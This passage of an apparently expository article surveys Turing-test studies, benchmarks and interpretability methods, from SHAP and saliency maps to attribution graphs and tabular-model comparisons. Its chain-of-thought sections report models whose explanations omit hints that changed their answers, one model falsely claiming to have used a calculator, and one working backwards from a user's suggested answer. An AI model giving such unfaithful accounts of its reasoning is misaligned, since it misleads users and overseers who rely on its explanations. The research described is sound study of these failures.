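Jones and Bergen's records partly support him. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They most often based their verdicts on linguistic style, such as typing errors. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Not knowing something was one of the better signs that a witness was human, so a machine may have to hide what it knows in order to pass.

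Jones and Bergen reply that style alone cannot explain a program's success. To win half its games, a program has to seem more human than the real people it faces, and Jones and Bergen doubt that superficial tricks could achieve this. But they underestimate style. If an interrogator judges by slang, a program that uses slang will beat a person who writes carefully, whatever their other abilities.

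The Finnish judges made this mistake often. Segersven and Henttonen scored each strategy from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). Judging by language scored −0.35, worse than guessing. Asking about memories, feelings and tastes scored 0.14, and looking for known weaknesses of language models scored 0.29. One judge asked what advice the respondents would give their ten-year-old selves. One answer recommended exercising earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The other was less specific but used colloquial forms and left out a comma, and the judge's assessment mentioned only those features.

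Levesque and others proposed a test that conversational tricks would not help with. It consists of short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer to the suitcase. By 2019 a language model could solve about 90 per cent of the original puzzles. Levesque had a good case against conversation as a measure of intelligence, but his alternative also scored only the answers, and trained networks did well on it too.

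### Block's look-up table

Block imagined a machine that would pass the test with no intelligence. Its programmers, who have unlimited time, write down every sensible conversation of a certain length. Each time the interrogator types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and sends the next line. Every reply is sensible because a person wrote it, and the machine only looks it up.

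An inspector could trace any of its replies to one entry, and the method takes a few sentences to explain. Passing the test therefore does not logically require an opaque mechanism. But the table would be far too large for anyone to survey. It would also have the fault Michie found in Thompson's chess endgame table, which contained the right moves but no ideas. To find out why a reply was good, the inspector would have to ask the person who wrote it.

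Nobody could build the table anyway. In Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, a typical conversation had 22 messages, about half of them from the interrogator. If the interrogator chose each message from only a million possibilities, there would be 10⁶⁶ possible sequences of 11 messages. Each sequence would need its own entry, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Proudfoot notes that Block concedes the machine is not physically possible, and her definition of intelligence excludes it by referring to the actual world.

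Newman had raised the same difficulty about chess in 1952. He said one could write a routine in an hour or so that analysed every variation and found the best move, but it would take thousands of millions of years to finish. Turing replied that time was the real technical problem. Newman's routine, like Block's table, is easy to understand but useless in practice. Such examples show that a winner need not be opaque in principle, but they give no reason to expect that anyone could build a transparent one.

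### Prizes and benchmarks

Actual competitions are better evidence of which programs win when judged by their output. From 1991 to 2019, the Loebner Prize went each year to the program that judges found most humanlike, usually in typed conversation. The chatbot ALICE won three times, and Mitsuku, a later chatbot in the same style, won five times. Both relied on patterns and replies that people had written by hand. For most of those years, the judges chose programs whose authors could read the rules. Judges in this kind of contest do not care how the programs work, so opaque systems gain an advantage only once they give better answers.

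UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* calls the Turing test "a major scientific benchmark", but developers rarely used it to choose between designs. They relied much more on benchmarks with fixed answers. The best known was the ImageNet challenge, an annual image-recognition contest that began in 2010. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs in a thousand categories. The organisers then supplied new photographs and withheld the labels. A program could offer five labels for each photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

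In a 2012 contest to classify photographs, a deep network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, while the runner-up's was 26.2 per cent. The network had about 60 million parameters. The runner-up also learned from the photographs, but it used visual features that people had designed. The contest did not pit deep networks against expert systems, which had lost ground much earlier. Within a few years, nearly all the leading entries were deep networks.

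ImageNet's scoring followed Newman's rule, since the organisers compared labels and did not assess methods. Unlike the imitation game, it had no interrogator. Jones and Bergen observe that most current benchmarks are narrow and fixed, so a program may score well by memorising answers or exploiting shortcuts, whereas an interrogator can follow up on a suspicious reply. Neither arrangement gives developers a reason to make their systems intelligible. An ImageNet team that made its program readable without lowering the error rate would not have ranked higher.

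## How much can be read from inside a network: laboratory studies

Researchers have therefore mostly had to extract explanations from existing networks. They can now identify many of the concepts a large language model uses, trace some of the steps that lead to certain outputs, and sometimes change an output predictably by editing those steps. They cannot yet fully explain how a large network reached a decision, and some of the explanations that are easiest to read are wrong.

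### Explanations from outside the network

The best-known early tools are post hoc, meaning that a separate method computes the explanation after training and leaves the model unchanged. LIME, published in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula that approximates the model's outputs near that case. SHAP, published in 2017, divides the credit for an output among the facts of the case. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members.

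The loan network is small enough to work out SHAP values by hand. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the chance of approval is 3 in 8, or 37.5 per cent, before the bank knows anything about the applicant. SHAP adds the facts about an applicant one at a time and records how much each changes that chance. For an applicant with low debt and a clean record but no steady income, adding the debt first raises the chance to 50 per cent, and the lack of income then cuts it to 0. If the lack of income comes first, it cuts the chance from 37.5 per cent to 0, and the other facts change nothing. Because each fact's effect depends on the order, SHAP averages that effect over all six possible orders.

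| Fact | Average change in the chance of approval |
|---|---|
| No steady income | −45.8 points |
| Low debt | +4.2 points |
| No missed payments | +4.2 points |

The three values add up to −37.5, which takes the chance from 37.5 per cent to 0. The applicant can correctly conclude from them that the lack of a steady income decided the case. But SHAP values are calculated only from verdicts, so the bank's decision tree, which gives the same verdicts, gets exactly the same values although it works quite differently. The values show what the verdicts depend on, but not how the model computed them. That may be enough for a bank that has to show whether its decisions depend on age. With many facts, however, there are too many combinations to work through, so programs generally have to estimate the values.

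Saliency maps use more of the network's interior. They are common for image classifiers, where they highlight the pixels that seem to matter most. The simplest kind measures the gradient, which is how much the score would change if each input changed slightly. For the same loan applicant, a small rise in x1 increases h1 and reduces h2 equally, so the score rises by twice that amount. A small change in x2 or x3 affects h1 and h2 equally, and the effects cancel out. The saliency values are 2, 0 and 0, which again correctly identify income.

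An applicant with all three merits gets the values 2, 0 and 0 as well. This time they are misleading, because approval also requires either low debt or a clean record. Each of these gets a 0 because the other is enough to meet that requirement, and the gradient measures the effect of small changes to one input at a time.

### Saliency maps that ignored the network

People often judged saliency maps by eye, so a map that highlighted the bird in a photograph seemed to explain well why the network had recognised it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depended on what the network had learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and computed the maps again. This destroys the network's ability to recognise anything, so a faithful map should change.

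Plain gradient maps changed, as did those from GradCAM, a method that uses the network's last image-processing layer. Two other methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps as before. Some other methods still showed an outline of the bird after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the wrong labels. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if its shape explained the network's answer. They also point out that the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines without using a trained network, looks strikingly similar to some saliency maps. A reader who finds such a map convincing may simply be recognising the object in the picture.

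*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the result depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures of several objects, with only one determining the label. Guided Backprop highlighted that object and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed the sanity check. The objection weakens the case against particular methods, but it also makes the maps harder to rely on, because a method that passes on one task may fail on another, and nobody knows what the correct map for a real photograph would be.

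### Why single units rarely have one meaning

To explain the process itself, researchers have to find out what the numbers inside a network represent. This is hard to do one unit at a time, because many units respond to several apparently unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over several of them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a simple example in which units 1 and 2 together mean "cat", units 1 and 3 mean "chair", and units 2 and 3 mean "bread". Unit 1 is then active for both cats and chairs, so it has no meaning by itself.

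Representing each concept by a pair of units gains nothing with three units, which could represent one concept each, but a hundred units form 4,950 pairs. The drawback is interference. A text about a cat on a chair activates all three units, including the pair that represents bread. Superposition therefore works best when only a few of the possible concepts occur together, as in most texts.

Some units may be easier to read than they first appeared. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes an image-recognition unit that responded to both the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars, a standard example of a meaningless mixture. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, noticed that it also responded to cats' faces and pool tables, and concluded that it detected pointed things. In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the units in GPT-2 XL, an early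 language model. Using newer AI tools, he estimated that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 had one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that it would be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a unit does, because it may do something different in combination with others.

### Separating the features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo superposition. Researchers run many texts through the original network and record its activations, the values its units take. They then train the autoencoder to rebuild each set of activations, x, from a small selection of directions, d1, d2 and so on, each multiplied by an amount z:

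x̂ = z1·d1 + z2·d2 + z3·d3 + …

Training minimises the sum of two terms, where λ sets the balance between them:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z1 + z2 + z3 + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many directions. In the cat example, the activations are (1, 1, 0). The autoencoder could rebuild them from one direction for unit 1 and another for unit 2, but a single direction for "cat" has a lower penalty. Researchers call these directions features, and label each by looking at the texts that activate it most.

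Researchers used the method on small language models to find features for legal terminology and DNA sequences, and later work extended it to large commercial models. But Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that an autoencoder can score well without finding the right features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, so they knew which features the autoencoders should find. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types of autoencoder they tested reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. However, three types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the best type recovered 43 per cent.

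They also ran a test on real language models that resembles the one for saliency maps. They trained some autoencoders normally and kept parts of others at or near random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the normal ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at finding a feature for a given concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 at changing a model's output by editing features.

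Some of the restricted autoencoders were less random than this comparison suggests. Training could move their directions away from the random starting values until the cosine of the angle between old and new fell to 0.8, so the learned component could be up to three-quarters as large as the random one. The results therefore do not prove that the features are meaningless, but they do show that a feature can have a sensible label and a good score without matching a distinction the network itself uses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no general theorem says the recovered features are a model's unique and complete set of concepts. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams that mapped the same model got different results, and a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

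### Tracing a single output

A list of active features does not explain an output, because it leaves out how the features affected one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* to show these effects. They applied the method to a small test model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's lighter commercial models.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its attention layers move information from one token to another, and its other layers process the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to do the work of these other layers using features in place of the original units. For a particular prompt, they copy the attention patterns from the original model and add an error term wherever the replacement's results differ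 from the original's. The replacement then gives exactly the same output, and the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

effect = activity of the first feature × weight of the connection

A feature with an activity of 3 adds 1.5 to the next feature's input if the connection between them has a weight of 0.5. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A program removes the ones that matter least, and the researchers group related features by hand.

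The resulting graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, since the replacement may reach the same output in a different way. To test it, the researchers suppress or activate a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the graph. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which together with features for capitals led to "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

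Their best-known example is the sum 36 + 59. The graph contained two parallel paths. One estimated the total at about 92. The other computed only the last digit, using features that acted like a memorised table in which 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school.

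That account justifies the answer, because the school method does give 95, but it does not explain how the network produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and that its own method of adding developed separately during training.

A medical example is closer to the decisions people want explained. The researchers described to Haiku a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. In the graph, features for pregnancy and, less strongly, blood pressure activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt had not named. The preeclampsia features then promoted other symptoms of the condition. When the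 researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits the main alternative diagnosis, a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder.

This explanation is much like MYCIN's reply when a doctor typed WHY, since both connect a question to the diagnosis it would help to confirm. But MYCIN printed the rule it was applying, whereas explaining Haiku's question took specialists, a second model with millions of features and a series of experiments. This was also a textbook case. In another case, Haiku suggested asking a man with fatigue and swollen ankles about chest pain, and the graph connected his listed symptoms only weakly to the heart condition behind that suggestion.

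### Where tracing fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successful cases, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model did.

A major gap in the method is that it copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to choose the year in which the Second World War ended from three options. The graph showed that it answered B because a feature marking correct answers was active at option B. It did not show the most important step, how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. Similarly, a graph of a loan refusal could trace the decision to a feature for "bad risk" without showing what had activated that feature.

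The error terms hide other steps. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled capitals, the model refused. Errors accounted for nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled words, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer, which are active unless something suppresses them. The model may invent an answer because these features are inactive, and a graph of active features would not show this.

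Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve. When they altered a feature in both the replacement model and the original model, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged in later layers.

Newer work has done more to extend these methods than to close their gaps. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds attribution graphs for models that take both images and text, but human experts still derive the final circuit from each graph. Techno-Science's *Forschende untersuchen das Gehirn einer KI und manipulieren ihre Antwort* reports on DISCOVER, a method that locates both the items in a prompt and the roles they play. In one example, the prompt was −2 + 3 × −4, which equals −14. The researchers left the prompt unchanged but replaced the representation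 of the 3 inside OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS with that of an 8. The model answered −34, which is correct for −2 + 8 × −4. Across 31 kinds of edit in arithmetic, logic, programming and language, the answers changed as predicted in 90.3 per cent of cases.

That is strong evidence that the researchers had found representations the model uses. But the tasks were well defined, and the researchers already knew what role each element should play. Nobody has a comparable formula for what a large model should do with a loan application or a medical history.

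### Training networks to be legible

Engineers can train a network to be easier to read instead of deciphering an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe doing this at OpenAI with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero, until only about one weight in a thousand was left in the sparsest models. Each unit then had only a few connections, which made the network less likely to spread a concept over many units.

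The models were trained on Python code and tested on 20 simple tasks. In one task, the model had to close quoted text with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The complete circuit for this task has 12 components and 9 connections. One unit detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention step uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the other unit's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

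Gao and colleagues checked their circuits by switching off everything else in the network, which left performance on the task intact, and then by switching off only the circuit, which badly damaged performance. They also used one circuit to predict a mistake, a demanding test that few explanations of neural networks have passed. The circuit measured how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

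The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But for a fixed total size, removing more weights made a model less capable. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. They consider it infeasible to use the method to build leading models or to interpret existing ones fully, though they hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They also acknowledge that capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that cannot be described simply.

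Even in a sparse network, most of the remaining weights are hard to describe briefly. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time and recorded where in a body of text the network's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for where the weight mattered, such as "after a word for speaking". The researchers tested the rule on new text by restoring the weight only at places that fit the rule. The rule passed if this recovered at least 75 per cent of the weight's effect and the other places accounted for no more than 25 per cent.

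| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, trained on short stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model trained on general text | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but these descriptions cover only when a weight matters. They leave out what it contributes, so a person who had all of them would still be far from understanding the network.

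### Written reasoning as an explanation

Language models can also explain themselves in words. Many now write out their reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and users can ask any of them for an explanation afterwards. These explanations are the modern counterpart of MYCIN's answers to WHY and HOW, but MYCIN produced its answers from a record of the rules it had applied, whereas a language model generates an explanation as it generates any other text. This makes the model's explanation more like the canned text that Swartout warned might not match the program.

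One advantage of a chain of thought over an explanation written after the fact is that it can affect the answer, because the model writes it first and then uses it as input. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews work in which researchers cut chains short or inserted mistakes into them, and found that the effect on the final answer varied greatly from task to task.

Researchers usually test faithfulness by giving a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a cue that points to one option, such as a remark that the user favours it. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its explanation mentions the cue. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) tried seven kinds of cue. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length, mentioned the cue in 0 to 59 per cent of its switched answers, depending on the kind of cue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet,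 which had no such training, never exceeded 7 per cent. Another 2025 study, by Chen and colleagues, used six kinds of cue. Young reports that it found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1.

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and more than 40,000 runs. The share of influenced answers in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for a newer DeepSeek model. A model's type and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5 per cent) and to the user's opinion (53.9 per cent).

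Many systems show users only the final answer or a short summary, which is much less informative than the model's reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the reasoning with the final answer in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the result.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

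In more than half of the cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not. A company that keeps the reasoning therefore has better evidence than its customers do. But the count relied on keywords, and reasoning can mention a hint without stating that the hint changed the answer. The scoring method also affects the result. In an earlier comparison, Young applied three methods to the same cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

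Attribution graphs can sometimes show the computation behind such text. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to solve a problem that included the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly. In one version, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. In another, the user mentioned getting 4 as the final answer. Because the last step was to multiply by 5, the model worked backwards, divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the problem used the square root of 0.64 instead, the written steps matched the graph. A reader could not have told from the form of the text which of the three pieces of reasoning was faithful.

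Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought may help overseers notice dangerous behaviour even if it does not mirror the computation exactly. Monitoring requires only a warning sign, but a person who wants to know why a bank refused a loan needs the actual factor, and the hint tests suggest that the chain of thought may omit it.

Some researchers have tried to make the reasoning faithful by design. In a method by Lyu and colleagues, which Young describes, a language model translates a question into a symbolic program, and an ordinary interpreter runs the program to get the answer. Anyone can check how the answer follows from the program, as with MYCIN's rules. But the translation still comes from an opaque network, and many questions cannot be turned into a program.

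### Turning activations into text

A self-explanation may also fail because the model cannot report most of what happens inside it. According to a summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic researchers found in July 2026 that Claude has a small set of representations it can report on and reason with, and much more automatic processing beneath them. The method of adding 36 and 59 seems to belong to the automatic part.

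Anthropic has therefore looked for ways to put a model's activations into words without relying on the model's own account. The outputs of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs are still complicated and need interpretation, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model to describe a set of activations in ordinary language, and another to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. A description earns a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original. The trained systems recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

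These descriptions helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages written in English. They suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. People could confirm this mistake in the records and correct it.

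The descriptions can also be false. For a passage about a dynasty, a description might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are not, and that claims are more reliable if they recur over several neighbouring tokens. They use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they then check by other methods.

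For decisions about people, the most useful finding may be that the descriptions reveal traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the model can infer them from the text. A lender could use them to discover that its model had inferred an applicant's gender from an application that never stated it. The description would not show whether that inference affected the decision, so the lender would have to change or suppress the model's representation of gender and run the application again to find out.

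## Transparent and opaque models compared: accuracy and human use

A lender could avoid most of this investigation by choosing a model that people can read. Such a model might predict less accurately, and its benefit depends on whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. Researchers have tried to measure both effects.

### The DARPA chart and a false lesson about asthma

A well-known chart suggests that transparent models are much less accurate than opaque ones. DARPA, the US military's research agency, included it in a 2016 call for proposals on explainable AI. The chart ranks deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable learning method, and decision trees as the least accurate and most explainable. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that the chart isn't based on data and that its axes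 have no units. She also doubts that CART, a tree-learning program from 1984, can be fairly compared with a deep network from 2018.

Rudin also objects that the chart assumes models are compared only once, on a fixed dataset. Analysts usually study their first model, find problems in the data and try again, which is easier with a model they can read. Rudin helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. The team gained much more by interpreting the results and correcting the data.

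The best-known example of such a correction comes from medicine. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a program that learned readable rules from the same kind of records produced one under which asthma lowered a patient's risk of death. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the network, described the case with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

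The rule matched the records because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger. The network had probably learned the same pattern, and the researchers decided not to use the network on patients because they could not tell what else it had learned.

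Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on pneumonia records, with a separate curve for each fact:

score = f1(age) + f2(asthma) + f3(blood pressure) + …

Some versions also include terms for pairs of facts. The model was about as accurate as a random forest, and the asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. This time doctors could see the term, and the modellers could remove it without retraining the rest of the model.

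A higher accuracy score would not have exposed the mistake, because the test records came from the same hospitals as the training records and a model that treated asthma as protective scored better on them. Benchmarks based on historical records can therefore reward an error that would harm people once a hospital or bank acts on the predictions. Being able to read the model helped because doctors knew that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. They might have missed an equally false pattern in a less familiar measurement.

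### Three rules against COMPAS, and the FICO challenge

COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rudin compares it with a short list of rules that a program called CORELS learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
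3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. In all other cases, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list that minimises this sum:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but CORELS did it for the Florida data in under a minute. The list's rates of false alarms and missed reoffenders were about the same as those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The long COMPAS questionnaire also gives staff more chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1 per cent of the entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

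This is a good argument against buying COMPAS, but it has little bearing on neural networks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is opaque because the company keeps it secret. Rudin infers from its documentation that people could read the model if the company published it. The tie in accuracy may also mean that reoffending is hard to predict from records of this kind, whatever the method.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a challenge that asked entrants to build a black box that predicted whether borrowers would default, and then to explain it. The organisers did not ask for a readable model because they did not expect one to be good enough. Rudin and her colleagues submitted an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and it won the FICO Recognition Prize. Rudin reports that readable models performed as well as black boxes on the company's data.

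### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use readable models, and that post hoc explanations of black boxes are a poor substitute. An explanation that matched the black box in every case would make the black box unnecessary. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, a defendant cannot tell whether theirs is one of the other 10 per cent.

An explanation can also match a model's predictions but give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose a model predicts arrests using only age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A rule that includes race might reproduce most of the model's predictions, and a defendant who read that rule would wrongly believe that the model had used race.

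Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid organisations from deploying a black box when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require them to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. She writes that she has never found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box, despite working in medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance.

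She expects readable alternatives to exist because many different models usually fit a limited dataset almost equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set, and argues that if the set is large and varied, it probably includes a readable model. The argument is plausible but not a proof, and even if a readable model exists, it may be hard to find.

A large Rashomon set also makes it harder for people to find out why they were refused. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared ways of training additive models and found that equally accurate models could contradict one another, as the two loan models did after learning from Ana's and Ben's cases in different orders. A refused applicant who can read the bank's model may still ask why the bank did not choose another. Chang and colleagues also found that additive models that rely on very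 few facts can miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly.

*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) presents this variety as an opportunity and examines how to choose among equally accurate additive models to suit individual users. That might help an analyst who finds some curves easier to read than others. But a lender would have to use the same model for everyone, because equally accurate models can disagree about particular applicants.

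### Results on tables in 2025 and 2026

Rudin's claim that readable models are often as accurate as black boxes applies mainly to tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as income or age. Earlier research by the statistician David Hand, cited in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), supported her claim by finding that simple models often achieve more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. Newer benchmarks compare stronger methods of both kinds.

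*TabArena* (2025) ranks methods on 51 datasets with Elo ratings, as in chess. Each dataset works like a set of matches between methods, and a 400-point lead means the higher-rated method should win about ten times for every loss. The highest-rated readable entry was the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that can include terms for pairs of facts. CatBoost combines many decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The table gives results for tuned versions of four methods. Its last column shows how much lower, on average, the error of the best method on each dataset was than the listed method's error.

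| Method | Type | Elo | Gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | ensemble of decision trees | 1475 | 7.8% |
| TabM | neural network | 1455 | 7.7% |
| EBM | additive model | 1236 | 15.0% |
| Linear | weighted sum of facts | 882 | 31.4% |

These ratings imply that CatBoost should beat the EBM on about 80 per cent of datasets, and that the EBM should beat the linear model on nearly 90 per cent. But judging by the last column, the EBM's error was only about 8 per cent larger than CatBoost's. Choosing the EBM for its readability therefore means losing some accuracy, but less than the win rate suggests, and it keeps most of the gain over a linear model.

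On tabular data, the comparison has been between two opaque kinds of model, neural networks and ensembles of trees. CatBoost, an ensemble of trees, slightly outperforms TabM, a neural network. Because tree ensembles are as hard to explain as neural networks, this lead doesn't show that transparent models are more accurate.

Networks have since moved ahead. A tabular foundation model is a large network that developers train on many tables, often artificial ones. A user then gives it labelled cases from a new table, and it predicts the outcomes of other cases without further training. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that a model of this kind ranked first on TabArena in September 2026. According to *Seldon TFM family* (2026), LimiX-2-1016 led in November with a rating of 1998, ahead of Kumo-Tabular at 1971. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) notes that researchers still understand very little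 of how such models compute their predictions.

The gaps are narrower on a benchmark called BeyondArena, where some test cases come from later periods or different groups than the training cases. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives ratings for the benchmark's 98 classification datasets. The paper's new model, also called TabAbax, scored 1219, the foundation model TabICLv2 1176, CatBoost 1169 and linear models 949. Linear models were about 220 points behind CatBoost, compared with almost 600 on TabArena. The two benchmarks use different datasets, so this is only a hint that opaque models lose some of their advantage when new cases differ from old ones.

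### What a lender would give up

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. It measured accuracy mainly by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The study also repeated the test on suitable datasets with fewer records and with fewer defaults.

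| Method | All 14 datasets | Only 750 records per dataset | Defaults reduced to 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 (foundation model) | 0.764 | 0.700 | 0.718 |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | 0.677 | 0.683 |
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.673 | 0.689 |

TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of the 14 datasets, but the difference was often too small to matter. Its lead over logistic regression, the transparent model in the comparison, was clearer. Out of every 100 pairs of one defaulter and one good borrower, TabPFN-3 ranked about five more pairs correctly than logistic regression did. When defaults were very rare, logistic regression outperformed CatBoost.

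Logistic regression also predicted the overall default rate more accurately, which AUC does not measure. Its average prediction differed from the actual rate by 0.08 percentage points, while TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on every dataset, by an average of 1.42 points. A bank that used TabPFN-3's predictions to decide how much money to set aside for losses would have to correct them, but a bank that only ranked applicants would not.

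The 33 methods included no additive model or single decision tree, so the comparison probably overstates how much accuracy a lender must give up to use a readable model. The EBM, which is additive, did far better than linear models on TabArena, and an additive model matched the black boxes in the FICO challenge.

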